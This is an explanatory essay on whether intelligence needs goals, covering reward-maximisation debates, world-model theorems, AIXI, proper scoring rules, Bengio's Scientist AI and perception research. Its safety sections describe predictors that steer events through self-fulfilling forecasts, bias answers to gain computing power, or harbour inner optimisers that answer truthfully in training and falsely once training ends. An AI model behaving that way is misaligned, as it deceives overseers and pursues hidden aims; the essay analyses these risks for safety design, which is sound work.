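*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists some recent achievements of AI systems. One system translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and another found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel and drafted fixes for them. These results count against Sutton's belief that language models are a poor starting point for AI. But they don't show that intelligence is possible without goals, because people had given the systems tasks to complete.

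Sutton's argument is therefore much stronger as an argument about action. A system that must choose what to do needs something that makes one choice better than another, but a system that only reports probabilities can be right or wrong without this.

### Whether reward is enough

In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton proposed that an agent could acquire all the abilities associated with intelligence by learning to maximise reward. They imagined a kitchen robot whose only reward is for cleanliness. To keep the kitchen clean, the robot would have to see which utensils are dirty, remember where things are, and understand people well enough to persuade children to make less mess.

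The claim that reward is enough for intelligence does not imply that intelligence needs reward. Exercise is enough to raise a person's heart rate, but fear can raise it too. Even if the kitchen robot learned to see and remember in order to keep the kitchen clean, another system might learn the same abilities by predicting video.

The claim may also be false. In *Reward is not enough*, Glukhov (2022) replies that the robot could maximise cleanliness by destroying every source of mess, including the pets, the children and their parents. Its designers would have to impose rules in advance, because no family could let it learn by trial and error that killing is wrong. They could build the rules into the reward, but then much of the intelligence would come from the designers.

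The murderous robot is a strong objection to using a single reward to get the behaviour people want, but a weaker one to the claim about abilities, because the robot would still have to recognise the children and predict where they would be. Glukhov's better argument against that claim is that blind trial and error takes too long. A robot might eventually discover by chance what a spotless glass is, but only after many attempts with a human evaluator always present. Showing it examples of clean glasses would be faster, and it would then be learning from something other than reward.

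Glukhov also argues that reward explains human behaviour poorly. He thinks the typical innovator can expect a negligible or slightly negative reward, because most of the benefit goes to the rest of society. If a defender of reward says that innovators also value a sense of calling or fulfilment, Glukhov replies that nobody can then say exactly what innovators are maximising. Shah's twitching robot raised the same problem for utility functions.

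### Goals and models of the world

Patel and Sutton disagreed partly about whether language models contain a model of the world. The phrase is ambiguous. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use it for learned simulators and for systems that generate video, and that even a policy for choosing actions may implicitly contain a world model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines a world model precisely, as an approximation of the probability that the world will move from one state to another after a given action. The paper proves that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned such a model.

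The proof works by extracting the model from the agent's choices. Suppose a robot has to push a sticky door 100 times, and someone offers it a choice of two goals. It can aim for the door to open at most 60 times, or for it to open more than 60 times. A competent robot picks whichever result is more likely. If it prefers "more than" for every threshold below 70 and "at most" for every higher one, its choices reveal that the door opens on about 70% of pushes. The robot need not have that number written down anywhere. The general result is:

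$$\left|\hat{P}_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P_{ss'}(a)\,\bigl(1 - P_{ss'}(a)\bigr)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

*P* is the true probability that action *a* takes the world from state *s* to state *s′*, and *P̂* is the estimate recovered from the agent's choices. *n* is the largest number of steps in the goals the agent can handle. *δ* is its failure rate, so an agent with *δ* = 0.5 succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent. For a transition that happens half the time, the estimate is off by at most 0.1 if the agent is perfect at goals of up to 51 steps, and by at most 0.01 if it is perfect at goals of up to 5,001 steps. An agent with *δ* = 0.5 has to handle goals of up to 101 steps to guarantee an error of at most 0.1.

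The theorem assumes that the world has finitely many states, that its rules never change and that the agent sees everything. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action doesn't need a world model, so the requirement comes from pursuing goals over several steps. They show only that the agent's policy encodes the information, not that the agent uses it to plan.

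A test of the method used an artificial world with 20 states and 5 possible actions. Agents trained on longer records could achieve longer goals, and the average error in the recovered model fell roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the goal's length. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions.

The theorem establishes that general goal-seekers have world models, but not that anything with a world model seeks goals. A system could store every transition probability for the sticky door and never push it. Richens and colleagues mention proposals for "passive oracles", which are essentially world models that do not act, and they note that an agent with a good model could still fail at its goals because it plans badly. Their experiment also shows that learning a world model requires little purpose. The agents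 got all their information about how their world worked from records of random actions, which were not aimed at any goal.

Genewein and colleagues describe a similar division in AIXI, the ideal agent that would score highest on Legg and Hutter's formula. Engineers could in principle put most of the difficult work into building its predictor, then add planning and decision-making to turn the predictor into a general agent. The theory does not require the predictor to have goals, though nobody can build AIXI because it would need calculations that no computer can complete.

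### Learning causes by watching

Someone could still object that the random actions were actions. In Sutton's description, too, the agent builds its transition model by acting and seeing what happens. A system that only watches may have trouble telling causes from correlations. If doctors give a drug mainly to their sickest patients, hospital records may show that people who take it die more often, even if it helps them. An experimenter can find out whether the drug helps by giving it to patients at random, but someone who has only the records must rely on data shaped by the doctors' choices.

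Andrew Lampinen and colleagues examined this problem in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023). In one setting, a neural network learned to imitate records of an expert who changed one variable at a time to find out which ones affected which, then used the results to reach a goal. The network could change variables itself only when the researchers tested it. It learned to experiment, and could do so on causal structures it had not seen in training. In harder cases, explanations in the training data helped networks learn such strategies. This may be relevant to language models, since people often explain in writing why one thing caused another.

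The result shows that a learner can acquire a method for discovering causes before trying anything itself, but not that watching is as good as acting. Lampinen and colleagues expect systems with active training to develop more robust strategies, and they don't know whether passive learning would work in practice without their simplifying assumptions. Their expert also had goals, though the learner needed none to benefit from the recordings.

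Richens and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Richens and Everitt that an agent able to adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned a causal model. Combining it with their own proof, they conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. Genewein and colleagues (2026) still warn that third-person observations can contain too little causal information for a system that has to make decisions. A passive system may therefore need records of other people's experiments, or help from someone who can run new ones, but neither would require it to have its own goal.

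### Discovery without a fixed objective

Some researchers think a fixed objective can make a system worse at discovery. The physicist David Deutsch argues in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019) that programmers can judge an ordinary AI program by criteria they choose beforehand, but a general intelligence has to create explanations that nobody could have specified. In 1900, for example, nobody could have written an objective that rewarded progress towards general relativity, because stating it required ideas that did not yet exist. Deutsch also thinks a general intelligence must be able to criticise and replace its own aims. This counts against building such a mind around one permanent reward, but it doesn't imply that the mind could lack aims altogether, since a person who gives up one project for another has a goal both before and after.

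The computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley tested a related idea with simulated robots in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011). A program evolved small neural networks to steer a robot through a maze. One version bred from the networks whose robots finished nearest the exit. The other, called *novelty search*, ignored the exit and bred from the networks whose robots finished in places unlike those earlier robots had reached. The harder of two mazes had dead ends close to the exit, so the first version filled its population with robots stuck behind a wall. It rarely solved that maze, while novelty search solved it in nearly every run.

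The maze shows that following a misleading measure of progress can hurt a searcher, which is a narrower claim than that goals impede intelligence. In a similar example from Legg and Hutter, an agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb it for no reward and then earn a larger one on the way down. An agent that looks only one step ahead never climbs, but one with the same goal that looks two steps ahead does. AIXI would likewise explore only where it expected exploration to bring more reward later. A searcher with limited foresight often can't tell which detours will help, so it may do better by valuing new results for their own sake. Sutton himself thinks an agent's reward should include something for its growing understanding of its environment.

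Novelty search lost most of its advantage when Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall of the maze, because robots could then be different simply by wandering off in new directions. The method also relied on a preference, since the breeding program ranked new behaviour above old, but the networks that solved the maze did not have that preference. They turned sensor readings into steering commands, and nothing in their evolution had rewarded them for heading towards the exit.

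## Prediction without preference

The ideal agent AIXI is a predictor with a goal attached. The predictor, now called *Solomonoff induction*, came first. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI, described it as an ideal way to predict how any sequence of observations will continue.

Write the observations so far as a string of 0s and 1s, *x*. The method considers every computer program whose output begins with *x*, and gives each program a weight that halves with every extra bit of length:

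$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

*U* is a general-purpose computer, *p* is a program and *ℓ(p)* is its length in bits. The probability that the next digit is 1 equals *M*(*x*1)/*M*(*x*), the share of the weight held by programs that print a 1 next. Suppose the string so far is 010101 and only two programs matter. One is 20 bits long and alternates for ever, and the other is 30 bits long and prints 010101 and then only 1s. The longer program has about a thousandth of the shorter one's weight, so the probability of a 1 is about 0.1%. If a 1 appears anyway, it rules out the shorter program and leaves all the weight on the longer one.

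If a program of *K* bits can describe the true source of the observations, the predictor gives that source a weight of at least about 2⁻ᴷ. The predictor's total log loss over an unlimited number of predictions therefore exceeds that of someone who knew the source from the start by at most about *K* bits, and no term in this calculation represents a preference.

Marcus Hutter turned this predictor into an agent by adding actions and rewards. At step *k*, AIXI takes the action

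$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \left(r_k + \cdots + r_m\right) \sum_{p\,:\,U(p,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,e_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Each *e* is the observation and reward *r* that the agent receives at one step, and *m* is the last step counted. The final sum is Solomonoff's, except that the programs take the agent's actions as input. Everything to its left adds up the rewards, averages them over possible futures and picks the action with the largest average. Without that part, the system could still predict the results of any series of actions, but it would have no basis for choosing among them.

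Like AIXI, Solomonoff's predictor can't be built, so engineers have to train a network to approximate it, and the training might produce goals that the ideal predictor doesn't have.

### Why honest forecasts score best

How the training program scores forecasts affects which forecast does best. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.7. Under log loss, the −log *q* penalty from the tumour example, a forecast of 0.7 receives a penalty of 0.357 if the event happens and 1.204 if it doesn't, for an average of 0.611. A forecast of 0.9 receives a penalty of only 0.105 if the event happens but 2.303 if it doesn't, for a higher average of 0.765.

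Other scores can reward exaggeration. A simple alternative charges the forecaster 1 − *q*, so that giving the outcome 90% costs 0.1. The two penalties compare as follows when the true probability is 0.7:

| Reported probability | Average log loss | Average of 1 − *q* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 0.70 | 0.611 | 0.420 |
| 0.90 | 0.765 | 0.340 |
| 0.99 | 1.389 | 0.304 |

The simple penalty keeps falling as the forecaster overstates its confidence. Log loss is lowest at the true probability. In general, if the true probability is *p* and the forecaster reports *r*, the extra cost is

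$$p \ln\frac{p}{r} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-r}$$

which is zero when *r* = *p* and positive otherwise. Statisticians call a score with this property *strictly proper*.

A proper score therefore pushes a learner towards honest probabilities, but only for the events it scores. A network scored on text learns probabilities for what people will write, whether or not it is true. This also assumes that a forecast doesn't change the probability of the event, which holds for the weather but not for elections or bank failures.

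### From human text to claims about the world

Bengio and his colleagues at LawZero are trying to address both problems with a design they call the Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes it as an alternative to AI agents. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out a formal safety case for the design's central component. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) compares the intended system to a very good simulator of the laws of physics, which people could trust because those laws don't favour any state of the world.

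First, software rewrites every record in the training data as either a factual observation or a *communication act*, a step called contextualisation. Direct measurements, the outputs of programs and proven theorems count as factual. Nearly everything else becomes a statement that a certain source said something on a certain date. For example, the claim that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards at 9.8 m/s² becomes a record that the Flat Earth Society's website said so in 2025, which is true even though the claim is false. Fornasiere and colleagues point out that if someone flooded the internet with flat-Earth text, a model trained on these records would learn more about the people who write such things, without necessarily treating their claims as true.

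Developers then train a neural network, the Predictor, to give the probability that a statement *y* is true in a context *x*. It starts from random weights, because a network that had already learned to imitate people might bring their goals with it. The training target is the Bayesian posterior:

$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n)$$

Here *D_n* is the dataset of *n* records and *P₀* is the prior, which gives the probability of each causal model of the world before any data. It favours models with shorter descriptions, much as Solomonoff's weights favour shorter programs.

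Such a system could learn facts from claims it doesn't trust, because it treats them as events to explain and doesn't have to repeat them. Suppose a drug has a 50% chance of working. If it works, there is a 90% chance that its manufacturer will say so, and if it doesn't, there is still a 60% chance that the manufacturer will say it works. By Bayes' rule, the manufacturer's claim raises the probability that the drug works to only 60%. An independent laboratory has an 80% chance of reporting success if the drug works and a 10% chance if it doesn't. If the laboratory also reports success, the probability rises to 92%.

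The network's direct answers to hard questions may be unreliable, so a second component, the Explainer, proposes intermediate statements that might bear on the answer, such as the steps of a proof. The Predictor estimates how likely these statements are, and the system averages over several sets of them. Whenever someone has claimed *x*, the Explainer must include "*x* is true" among the possible explanations for the claim. Fornasiere and colleagues allow the Explainer to produce misleading arguments because the Predictor evaluates them.

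Before the system releases an answer, a guardrail uses the Predictor again to estimate whether releasing it would make a specified harm more likely. The guardrail compares the log-odds of the harm, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), with and without the answer. If the answer would raise the probability from 1% to 2%, the log-odds would rise by 0.70, and a guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 would withhold the answer. Designers choose the harm and the threshold, so the system does act on a preference at this stage, but one that people wrote down and others can inspect.

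Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor honest in the limited sense that its answers should not depend on what they would cause. It can still be wrong, because its data may be poor, its prior bad or its approximation rough.

### A forecast that can sink a bank

A hypothetical bank will fail with probability 0.05 if the published forecast of its failure is below one half. If the forecast is one half or more, depositors will rush to withdraw their money and the bank will fail with probability 0.70. Either 0.05 or 0.70 would therefore be a correct forecast to publish.

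Publishing 0.05 has an average log loss of 0.199, compared with 0.611 for publishing 0.70, because a nearly certain outcome is easier to predict. If developers train a predictor on the losses that follow publication, training will strengthen whatever computations led to publishing 0.05. The predictor will then steer the bank toward the more predictable outcome, although its training rewarded only accuracy.

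In this case the steering saves the bank. But suppose a panic would make failure 99% likely. Publishing a forecast of 0.99 would then have an average loss of only 0.056, and the same training would favour that forecast even though it ruins the bank. Scoring the realised loss rewards a predictor for making outcomes predictable, whether or not they are good for anyone.

The remedy is to train the predictor on conditional questions. Instead of asking how likely the bank is to fail, the training program asks how likely it would be to fail if the published forecast were 0.05, or 0.30, or 0.70. The correct answers are 0.05, 0.05 and 0.70. Bengio and colleagues treat publication as an intervention, written "do", and look for a forecast that agrees with its own effects:

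$$q = Q\bigl(y \mid x,\ \mathrm{do}(\tilde{Q}(y \mid x) = q)\bigr)$$

*Q* is the Predictor's answer and *Q̃* is what the system publishes. Publishing 0.30 does not meet this condition, because the bank would then fail with probability 0.05. Publishing either 0.05 or 0.70 does meet it. Training does not reward the Predictor for the system publishing one rather than the other, because no training signal passes back through the published value.

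Bengio and colleagues give the choice between forecasts to the *scaffold*, the ordinary software around the Predictor, and require it to follow explicit criteria that people can audit. It could choose the forecast with the lower predicted harm and publish 0.05. Fornasiere and colleagues had earlier suggested choosing without regard to consequences, for example by taking the forecast that commits least about the future. If that means the most uncertain forecast, the software would publish 0.70 and probably cause the bank to fail. So even with an indifferent predictor, someone still needs to have a preference about the bank.

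Some situations have no accurate forecast. If a high forecast prompted a government rescue, the bank might fail with probability 0.70 after a forecast below 0.50 and 0.05 after any other. The scaffold would then look for the forecast closest to the resulting probability of failure. That forecast is just under 0.50, which is about 0.20 too low.

The 2025 proposal's simpler remedy was to have the AI make predictions about an imagined world where it doesn't exist or has no effect. That removes the incentive to steer events, but a depositor wants to know what will happen after the forecast is published. Conditional questions can cover that case, but their answers are hard to learn because historical data only show what followed the forecast that was actually published. Fornasiere and colleagues call answering them accurately an open problem. Bengio and colleagues suggest setting up toy situations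 in which forecasts affect events and adding the results to the training data.

### Consequence invariance

The bank illustrates a broader rule that Bengio and colleagues call *consequence invariance*. Nothing in training may favour a predictor because of the effects its answers would have. The rule covers the loss, the procedure for updating the weights, and the choice of which saved version of the network to keep. In his 2025 talk, Bengio applied it to anticipated effects as well as actual ones. If it didn't cover anticipated effects, a predictor that modelled its own future errors might learn to bias its answers so that engineers gave it more computing power, which would reduce those errors.

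The rule forbids choosing between models by their record on live forecasts, which forecasters' employers do all the time. A bank regulator would naturally keep the model with the best record, but in the second version of the example, that is the model that caused the panic. Developers could still compare models on past events that the forecasts couldn't have influenced. They may also add later outcomes, as ordinary records, to the data for a new predictor.

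Bengio and colleagues express the idea mathematically as a symmetry. They consider ways of relabelling possible futures that leave the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails in every future toss of a fair coin. A predictor is consequence-invariant if relabelling a question in this way never changes the predictor's answer.

In their example, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the chance of moving up equals the published forecast if the forecast is between 1/4 and 3/4, so every forecast in that range is accurate. A predictor could drive the number to 10 and keep it nearby by giving "up" a probability of 3/4 below 10 and 1/4 above it, and checking only its accuracy would not reveal this. The symmetry rules out this predictor. Swapping up and down turns −5 into 5, so a consequence-invariant predictor must give "up" at −5 the same probability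 as "down" at 5, but the steering predictor gives them 3/4 and 1/4.

The same rule allows a predictor to drive the number to 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. The protection depends on how many symmetries a situation has, which Bengio and colleagues call a critical caveat that they haven't analysed. They prove that the Bayesian posterior is consequence-invariant, so the target of training contains no preference between futures that are equivalent under the symmetry.

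### The chance of training a dangerous predictor

No training run reaches the target exactly, and a network might become dangerous on the way. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a limit set by the designers. They sort all possible predictors into narrow bands by their training loss, and prove that at every step *t* of training

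$$\nu_t(\text{dangerous}) \;\le\; C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

The left side is the probability that training has produced a dangerous predictor. Among randomly initialised networks, *R*_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band, and *C*_bad is the largest factor by which training multiplies that share. If at most one network in a billion is dangerous in each band, and training makes dangerous ones at most a thousand times more common, the chance that training produces one is at most one in a million. Given these two numbers, the proof is a few lines of algebra, so the safety case depends on whether they are small.

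The argument for a small *R*_shell is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a guardrail that checks a mental-health chatbot's messages. For the chatbot to seriously harm 100 healthy users, the guardrail might have to misjudge 100 critical messages to each user, a total of 10,000 errors in the same direction. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share of predictors making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio gave a similar illustration with the board game Go. If only one move in a hundred is good enough and a player needs about 100 such moves, random play succeeds with probability 10⁻²⁰⁰.

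These numbers probably overstate how rare dangerous predictors are, because one mistake can produce thousands of errors. A network that had wrongly learned that flattery is harmless might misjudge every flattering message. Bengio and colleagues say that their 1% is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. They also accept that the argument from rarity could fail if harmful errors lay in directions where the training loss hardly changes.

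The argument for a small *C*_bad is that training uses no information about consequences, so it could concentrate on dangerous predictors only by accident. That is plausible, but researchers can't calculate either number directly. A randomly initialised network almost never predicts as well as a trained one, so they can't simply count the dangerous networks in the bands that matter most. Finding many dangerous predictors in one band would disprove the claim that they are rare, but failing to find them would not prove it.

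The proofs apply to a working system only under several other assumptions. The network must approach the posterior when given enough computing power, its statements must keep their ordinary meanings, and nobody must have chosen the prior or the data to produce a harmful result. Even the ideal predictor must be safe behind its guardrail, which isn't guaranteed because many individually acceptable answers could add up to a large effect. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case resting on assumptions. It excludes deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes and the safety of agents built on top of the predictor.

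The system is still under development. Bengio and colleagues list requirements for contextualisation but have no finished algorithm for it, and they present no experiments with a trained Scientist AI. LawZero (2026) announced in July that NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components. According to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, the C$300 million will pay for the next phase of the work. Until someone trains such a predictor at scale, there is no evidence about how well it would understand the world compared with systems trained to pursue goals.

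### Goals that training might produce anyway

Evan Hubinger and colleagues warned in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) that training can produce a network that is itself an optimiser, meaning that it searches for outputs that do well by an objective of its own. Training for prediction could also produce one. For example, a network that predicts a chess master's moves may do better if it can search for good moves. It would use this search to predict the master, who is the one who wants to win. But another network might search in pursuit of a different aim and still predict accurately throughout training, so its training loss would look the same.

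Bengio and colleagues reply that such an *inner optimiser* would be one more kind of dangerous predictor, so the bound covers it. To cause the harms they have in mind, it would have to underestimate the risk on many related questions, and each false estimate would increase its loss. They also expect a strategic explanation to appear among the Explainer's statements, where an auditor could read it. But they concede that a network might hold beliefs it can't express in words. This is part of the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge* (getting a model to reveal what it knows), which they say they have only partly solved. Bengio holds that a well-trained system could withhold something it knew, but that people could trust its high-confidence assertions.

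The reply works best if the loss covers every question the predictor could face. A real training program samples only some of them, and a network could answer those correctly and others falsely without affecting the measured loss. The Predictor keeps no memory between questions, which makes a long deception harder to coordinate, but a question that mentions a recent event might reveal that training is over. The bound gives a reason to think inner optimisers with harmful aims would be rare, but it doesn't show that training for prediction can't produce them.

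An accurate predictor need not seek more computing power to become more accurate. The worry that any such predictor would do so comes from mistaking the training objective for a learned goal, an error Turner described in the case of reward. When the data are fixed, each update strengthens computations that improved an answer about those data, and none of those answers could have obtained more hardware.

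Human text is another possible source of goals, because the people who wrote it had goals. Fornasiere and colleagues note that a language model often behaves like an agent when it generates text, because it is imitating agents. Given the first half of a blackmail letter, it may write the second half. With contextualisation, the Scientist AI is meant to treat the letter as evidence about its writer and estimate how likely the writer was to carry out the threat.

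This separation is useful but easy to undo. Bengio and colleagues explain how to recover next-word probabilities from their design, to show that it loses none of a language model's predictive power. A short program could repeatedly choose the letter's next word according to those probabilities, and the result would be a language model that writes blackmail. Fornasiere and colleagues would therefore let the public ask only factual questions and block questions about what an agent would do.

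Contextualisation could also fail if the network learns to treat "*x* is true" as meaning "an educated person would say *x*". This might happen because, outside mathematics and science, the data contain few statements marked as factual. Bengio and colleagues think the training would discourage this, since one fact can explain what thousands of people have written, while a distorted meaning would have to fit all the same evidence. When a listener asked which part of the plan might be hardest, Bengio mentioned this kind of drift in meaning and said he couldn't completely rule it out. The proposed tests include pairs of questions that differ only in whether they ask what is true or what someone claimed.

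### Experiments and the software around the predictor

Scientists explain existing data and also decide what to measure next. A system with no wish to know more might seem unable to make that decision. Fornasiere and colleagues accept part of this objection. If two theories fit all past observations equally well, their system averages the predictions of both and has no drive to find out which theory is right.

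According to the 2025 proposal, probabilities can be used to design experiments. Suppose theories A and B are equally likely. In one experiment, the probability of a positive result is 0.9 if A is true and 0.1 if B is true. The expected reduction in uncertainty about the theories is 0.53 bits, out of the one bit needed to settle the matter. In a second experiment, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8, and the expected reduction is only 0.01 bits. A predictor can supply all these numbers without favouring either experiment, and a separate program can rank the experiments. The ranking treats information as valuable, but that preference can come from the laboratory that asked for the ranking.

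Bengio and colleagues handle searches and other tools in a similar way. The scaffold may look something up if this would improve the answer to the current question, and the result is added to that question's context. If software learns to choose the searches, its training must reward better predictions, not effects on the world. Under these rules, the whole system can gather evidence while the Predictor has no preference about the results. The system might not learn as quickly as an agent that experiments constantly. Bengio and colleagues leave the design of full agents to later work.

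If surrounding software can supply the goal of gathering information, it can supply other goals too. A programmer could list the possible actions, use the Predictor to estimate how likely each one is to bring about some result, and have the computer carry out the one most likely to succeed. This would be a small-scale version of AIXI. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the whole system may then be an agent even if the Predictor isn't. They reply that the system's goals would at least be written in code that people can inspect, and that a guardrail could block its worst actions.

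This is only a partial answer to worries about safety, because a malicious programmer can write a goal clearly and leave out the guardrail. But that risk doesn't show that understanding depends on goals. The bank's rescuers and a speculator betting on its collapse could ask the same predictor the same conditional questions, and both would get 0.05 and 0.70.

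## Perception: whether a system must act and want in order to see

LawZero's Predictor takes in sentences, which describe what someone else has already seen. A system that works from a camera must infer facts about objects from patterns of light, and some philosophers and psychologists doubt that anything could do this without moving around and having goals.

"Seeing" covers several abilities. A hiker at the edge of a stream recognises the grey shapes in the water as stones. She looks at the stones, not the trees. She also sees that one stone would hold her weight and that another, covered in weed, would make her fall in. A fixed camera could in principle recognise the stones. Looking at one thing rather than another is an action, even if only the eyes move, so something has to select it. Whether a stone is useful or dangerous depends on the hiker's legs and on whether a fall would hurt her.

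Needing to act is also different from needing a goal. A motorized security camera sweeps back and forth without any preference about what it films.

### Seeing as a way of acting

O'Regan and Noë (2001), in *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness*, argue that seeing is a way of exploring the world, rather than the result of the brain building an internal picture of it. This exploration is guided by practical knowledge of *sensorimotor contingencies*, the rules by which sensory input changes when the perceiver moves. When a hiker walks toward a stream, the image on her retina expands, and when she blinks, it goes blank. Blinking doesn't change the sound of the water, but turning her head changes which ear the sound reaches first. On this theory, sight differs from hearing because different rules govern it.

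The rules can also reveal shapes. If an eye moves along a very long straight line, the line keeps stimulating the same receptors, but the pattern changes if the eye moves off the line. This would hold even if someone had scrambled the fibres of the optic nerve, so a brain could detect straightness without forming a straight image.

O'Regan and Noë say that an animal sees only if it is exploring its surroundings and exercising its mastery of these rules. That sounds too strong, since people can recognise a photograph that appears too briefly for their eyes to move. But some of O'Regan and Noë's examples involve movements that the perceiver could make but doesn't. In one, a blind person holds a bottle without moving her hand. She gets little sensation from it, yet feels a whole bottle because her brain is tuned to what would change if she slid her hand upwards. A system that had learned how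 views change as a camera moves would have some of this knowledge, even if it had never moved a camera itself.

O'Regan and Noë's theory involves goals only in a weak sense. They describe a missile guidance system that keeps an enemy plane in its sights. If the missile turns left, the image of the plane shifts right, and a working system allows for this. They say the system has mastered the rules for tracking planes, but add that mastery makes sense only in relation to a system's behaviour and purpose. If a funfair used the same system for a ride with scary lunges, mastery would require different behaviour. In both cases people supply the purpose, and the missile needs no drive of its own, such as hunger.

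Enactivists, who hold that perception is skilled activity, have a more direct argument for goals. They say that learning to perceive requires a standard of success, which the perceiver's activity provides. A hand reaching for a cup either touches it or misses, and without some such test a learner could not tell which adjustments were improvements. The argument shows that a learner needs some way to be wrong, but a learner that predicts the next frame of a film can also be wrong, even if it never acts on what it sees.

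### The kittens in the carousel

Enactivists often cite an experiment published in 1963 by the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein. They raised kittens in the dark and put them in pairs into a lit carousel for three hours a day. As one kitten walked, a mechanism carried the other through equivalent movements. Both kittens saw much the same things, but only the walking kitten changed what it saw by moving itself. Held and Hein then tested the kittens on a visual cliff, where glass covers both a shallow drop and a deep one. The kittens that had walked distinguished the two sides, and those that had been carried did not.

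The passive kittens could still learn. In 1970 Hein and his colleagues had kittens ride as passengers for some time, then let them walk in the apparatus for a few hours a day. These kittens learned to stretch out their legs towards an approaching surface, but they needed significantly more practice than kittens that had always walked. Hein later reported in *Report of Progress and Proposed Studies* that kittens could not learn to reach for things by sight until they could walk by sight.

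In a follow-up, Hein and his colleagues let each kitten see through one eye while it walked and through the other while the apparatus carried it. The kittens passed the leg-stretching test and avoided the deep side of the cliff when they used the first eye, but failed both tests when they used the other. Each kitten had the same appetites and the same fear of falling whichever eye it used, so a lack of motivation can't explain the failures. Success depended on whether visual changes had accompanied the kitten's own movements.

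These experiments don't show whether a kitten without wants could learn to see. They varied whether a kitten produced its own movement, but every kitten had wants. They also tested whether kittens could guide their legs by sight, which is different from recognising what is there. A kitten that steps towards the deep side may see the drop but not have learned to use sight to place its paws.

Later researchers had trouble repeating the result. In 1988 Richard Walk and his colleagues let some kittens that could not walk around watch toy cars racing on a track. These kittens learned to distinguish depth, but others that had similar light and nothing interesting to watch did not. Walk and his colleagues concluded that the passengers in the original experiment had probably paid too little attention. This is the closest the kitten research comes to showing that a motive matters, because the cars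 held the animals' interest. However, the kittens often moved their heads as they watched, so movement may have helped too. Interest may also matter only because it directs attention, which an engineer can do for a machine by choosing what it processes.

Experiments on people also gave mixed results. In Held's studies, people wearing prisms that shifted their view to one side adapted if they walked around, but not if someone pushed them in a wheelchair. Other experimenters found that people could adapt when someone else moved them, or even without moving. The psychologist Irving Rock concluded in 1966 that movement matters because it lets people register certain information. If he was right, a machine that could get the same information another way would not need to move.

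### Learning to see from video

*Self-supervised learning* is one such way. The network learns from images or video that nobody has labelled, by predicting parts of the data from other parts. V-JEPA, a video network from Meta, learns as follows:

1. A program hides part of a video clip, such as one region of the picture over several frames.
2. A network called the encoder turns what remains into a list of numbers, known as a representation.
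3. A second network, the predictor, uses that list to guess the representation of the hidden part.
4. A copy of the encoder processes the complete clip and produces the representation that the predictor should have guessed.
5. The training program measures the distance between the two and adjusts the networks to reduce it.

Written as a formula, the loss is

$$L = \lVert P(E(\tilde{x})) - \bar{E}(x) \rVert$$

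where *x* is the relevant part of the complete clip, *x̃* is the clip with that part hidden, *E* is the encoder, *P* is the predictor and *Ē* is the copy. Because the network predicts representations rather than pixels, it can ignore details that nobody could predict, such as the exact pattern of ripples on the stream. But it could also reduce the loss to zero by giving every clip the same representation. Engineers prevent this by updating the copy slowly and not letting the loss adjust it directly.

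Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, tested what such a network learns about physical objects. They borrowed a method from research on infants, who tend to look longer at events that seem impossible. They showed V-JEPA pairs of videos that differed in one respect. For example, a ball rolls behind a screen and reappears in one video but never comes out in the other. They compared V-JEPA's predictions with the representations of the frames that followed and treated the size of the error as surprise. V-JEPA was correct if its surprise was greater for the impossible video, so guessing would score 50%. It had no training on these tests.

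V-JEPA scored 98% on the IntPhys test set, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel-lab. VideoMAEv2, a network that predicted pixels, scored only slightly better than untrained networks, as did Qwen2-VL-7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two models trained mainly on text. Those two models took a different test, in which they had to say which video was impossible. These are all best-case scores, because each method used the length of video context that suited it best for each property. On a separate IntPhys test, V-JEPA did at least as well as people recruited online for every property tested.

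Its success depended on the kind of event. These are average scores for a smaller version of V-JEPA:

| Property and test | V-JEPA | Untrained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Objects persist when out of sight (IntPhys) | 85.7% | 51.4% |
| Objects persist when out of sight (InfLevel-lab) | 72.1% | 52.5% |
| Objects need support (GRASP) | 98.1% | 58.4% |
| Unsupported objects fall (GRASP) | 74.9% | 55.3% |
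| Moving objects keep moving (GRASP) | 62.0% | 54.3% |

On GRASP, V-JEPA was not significantly better than untrained networks at detecting impossible collisions, solid objects passing through each other or changes of colour. Garrido and colleagues suspect that it receives too few frames per second to capture precise interactions. But a version trained on only 128 hours of video scored above chance on IntPhys. They take this as evidence that a system can learn basic facts about objects without having them built in.

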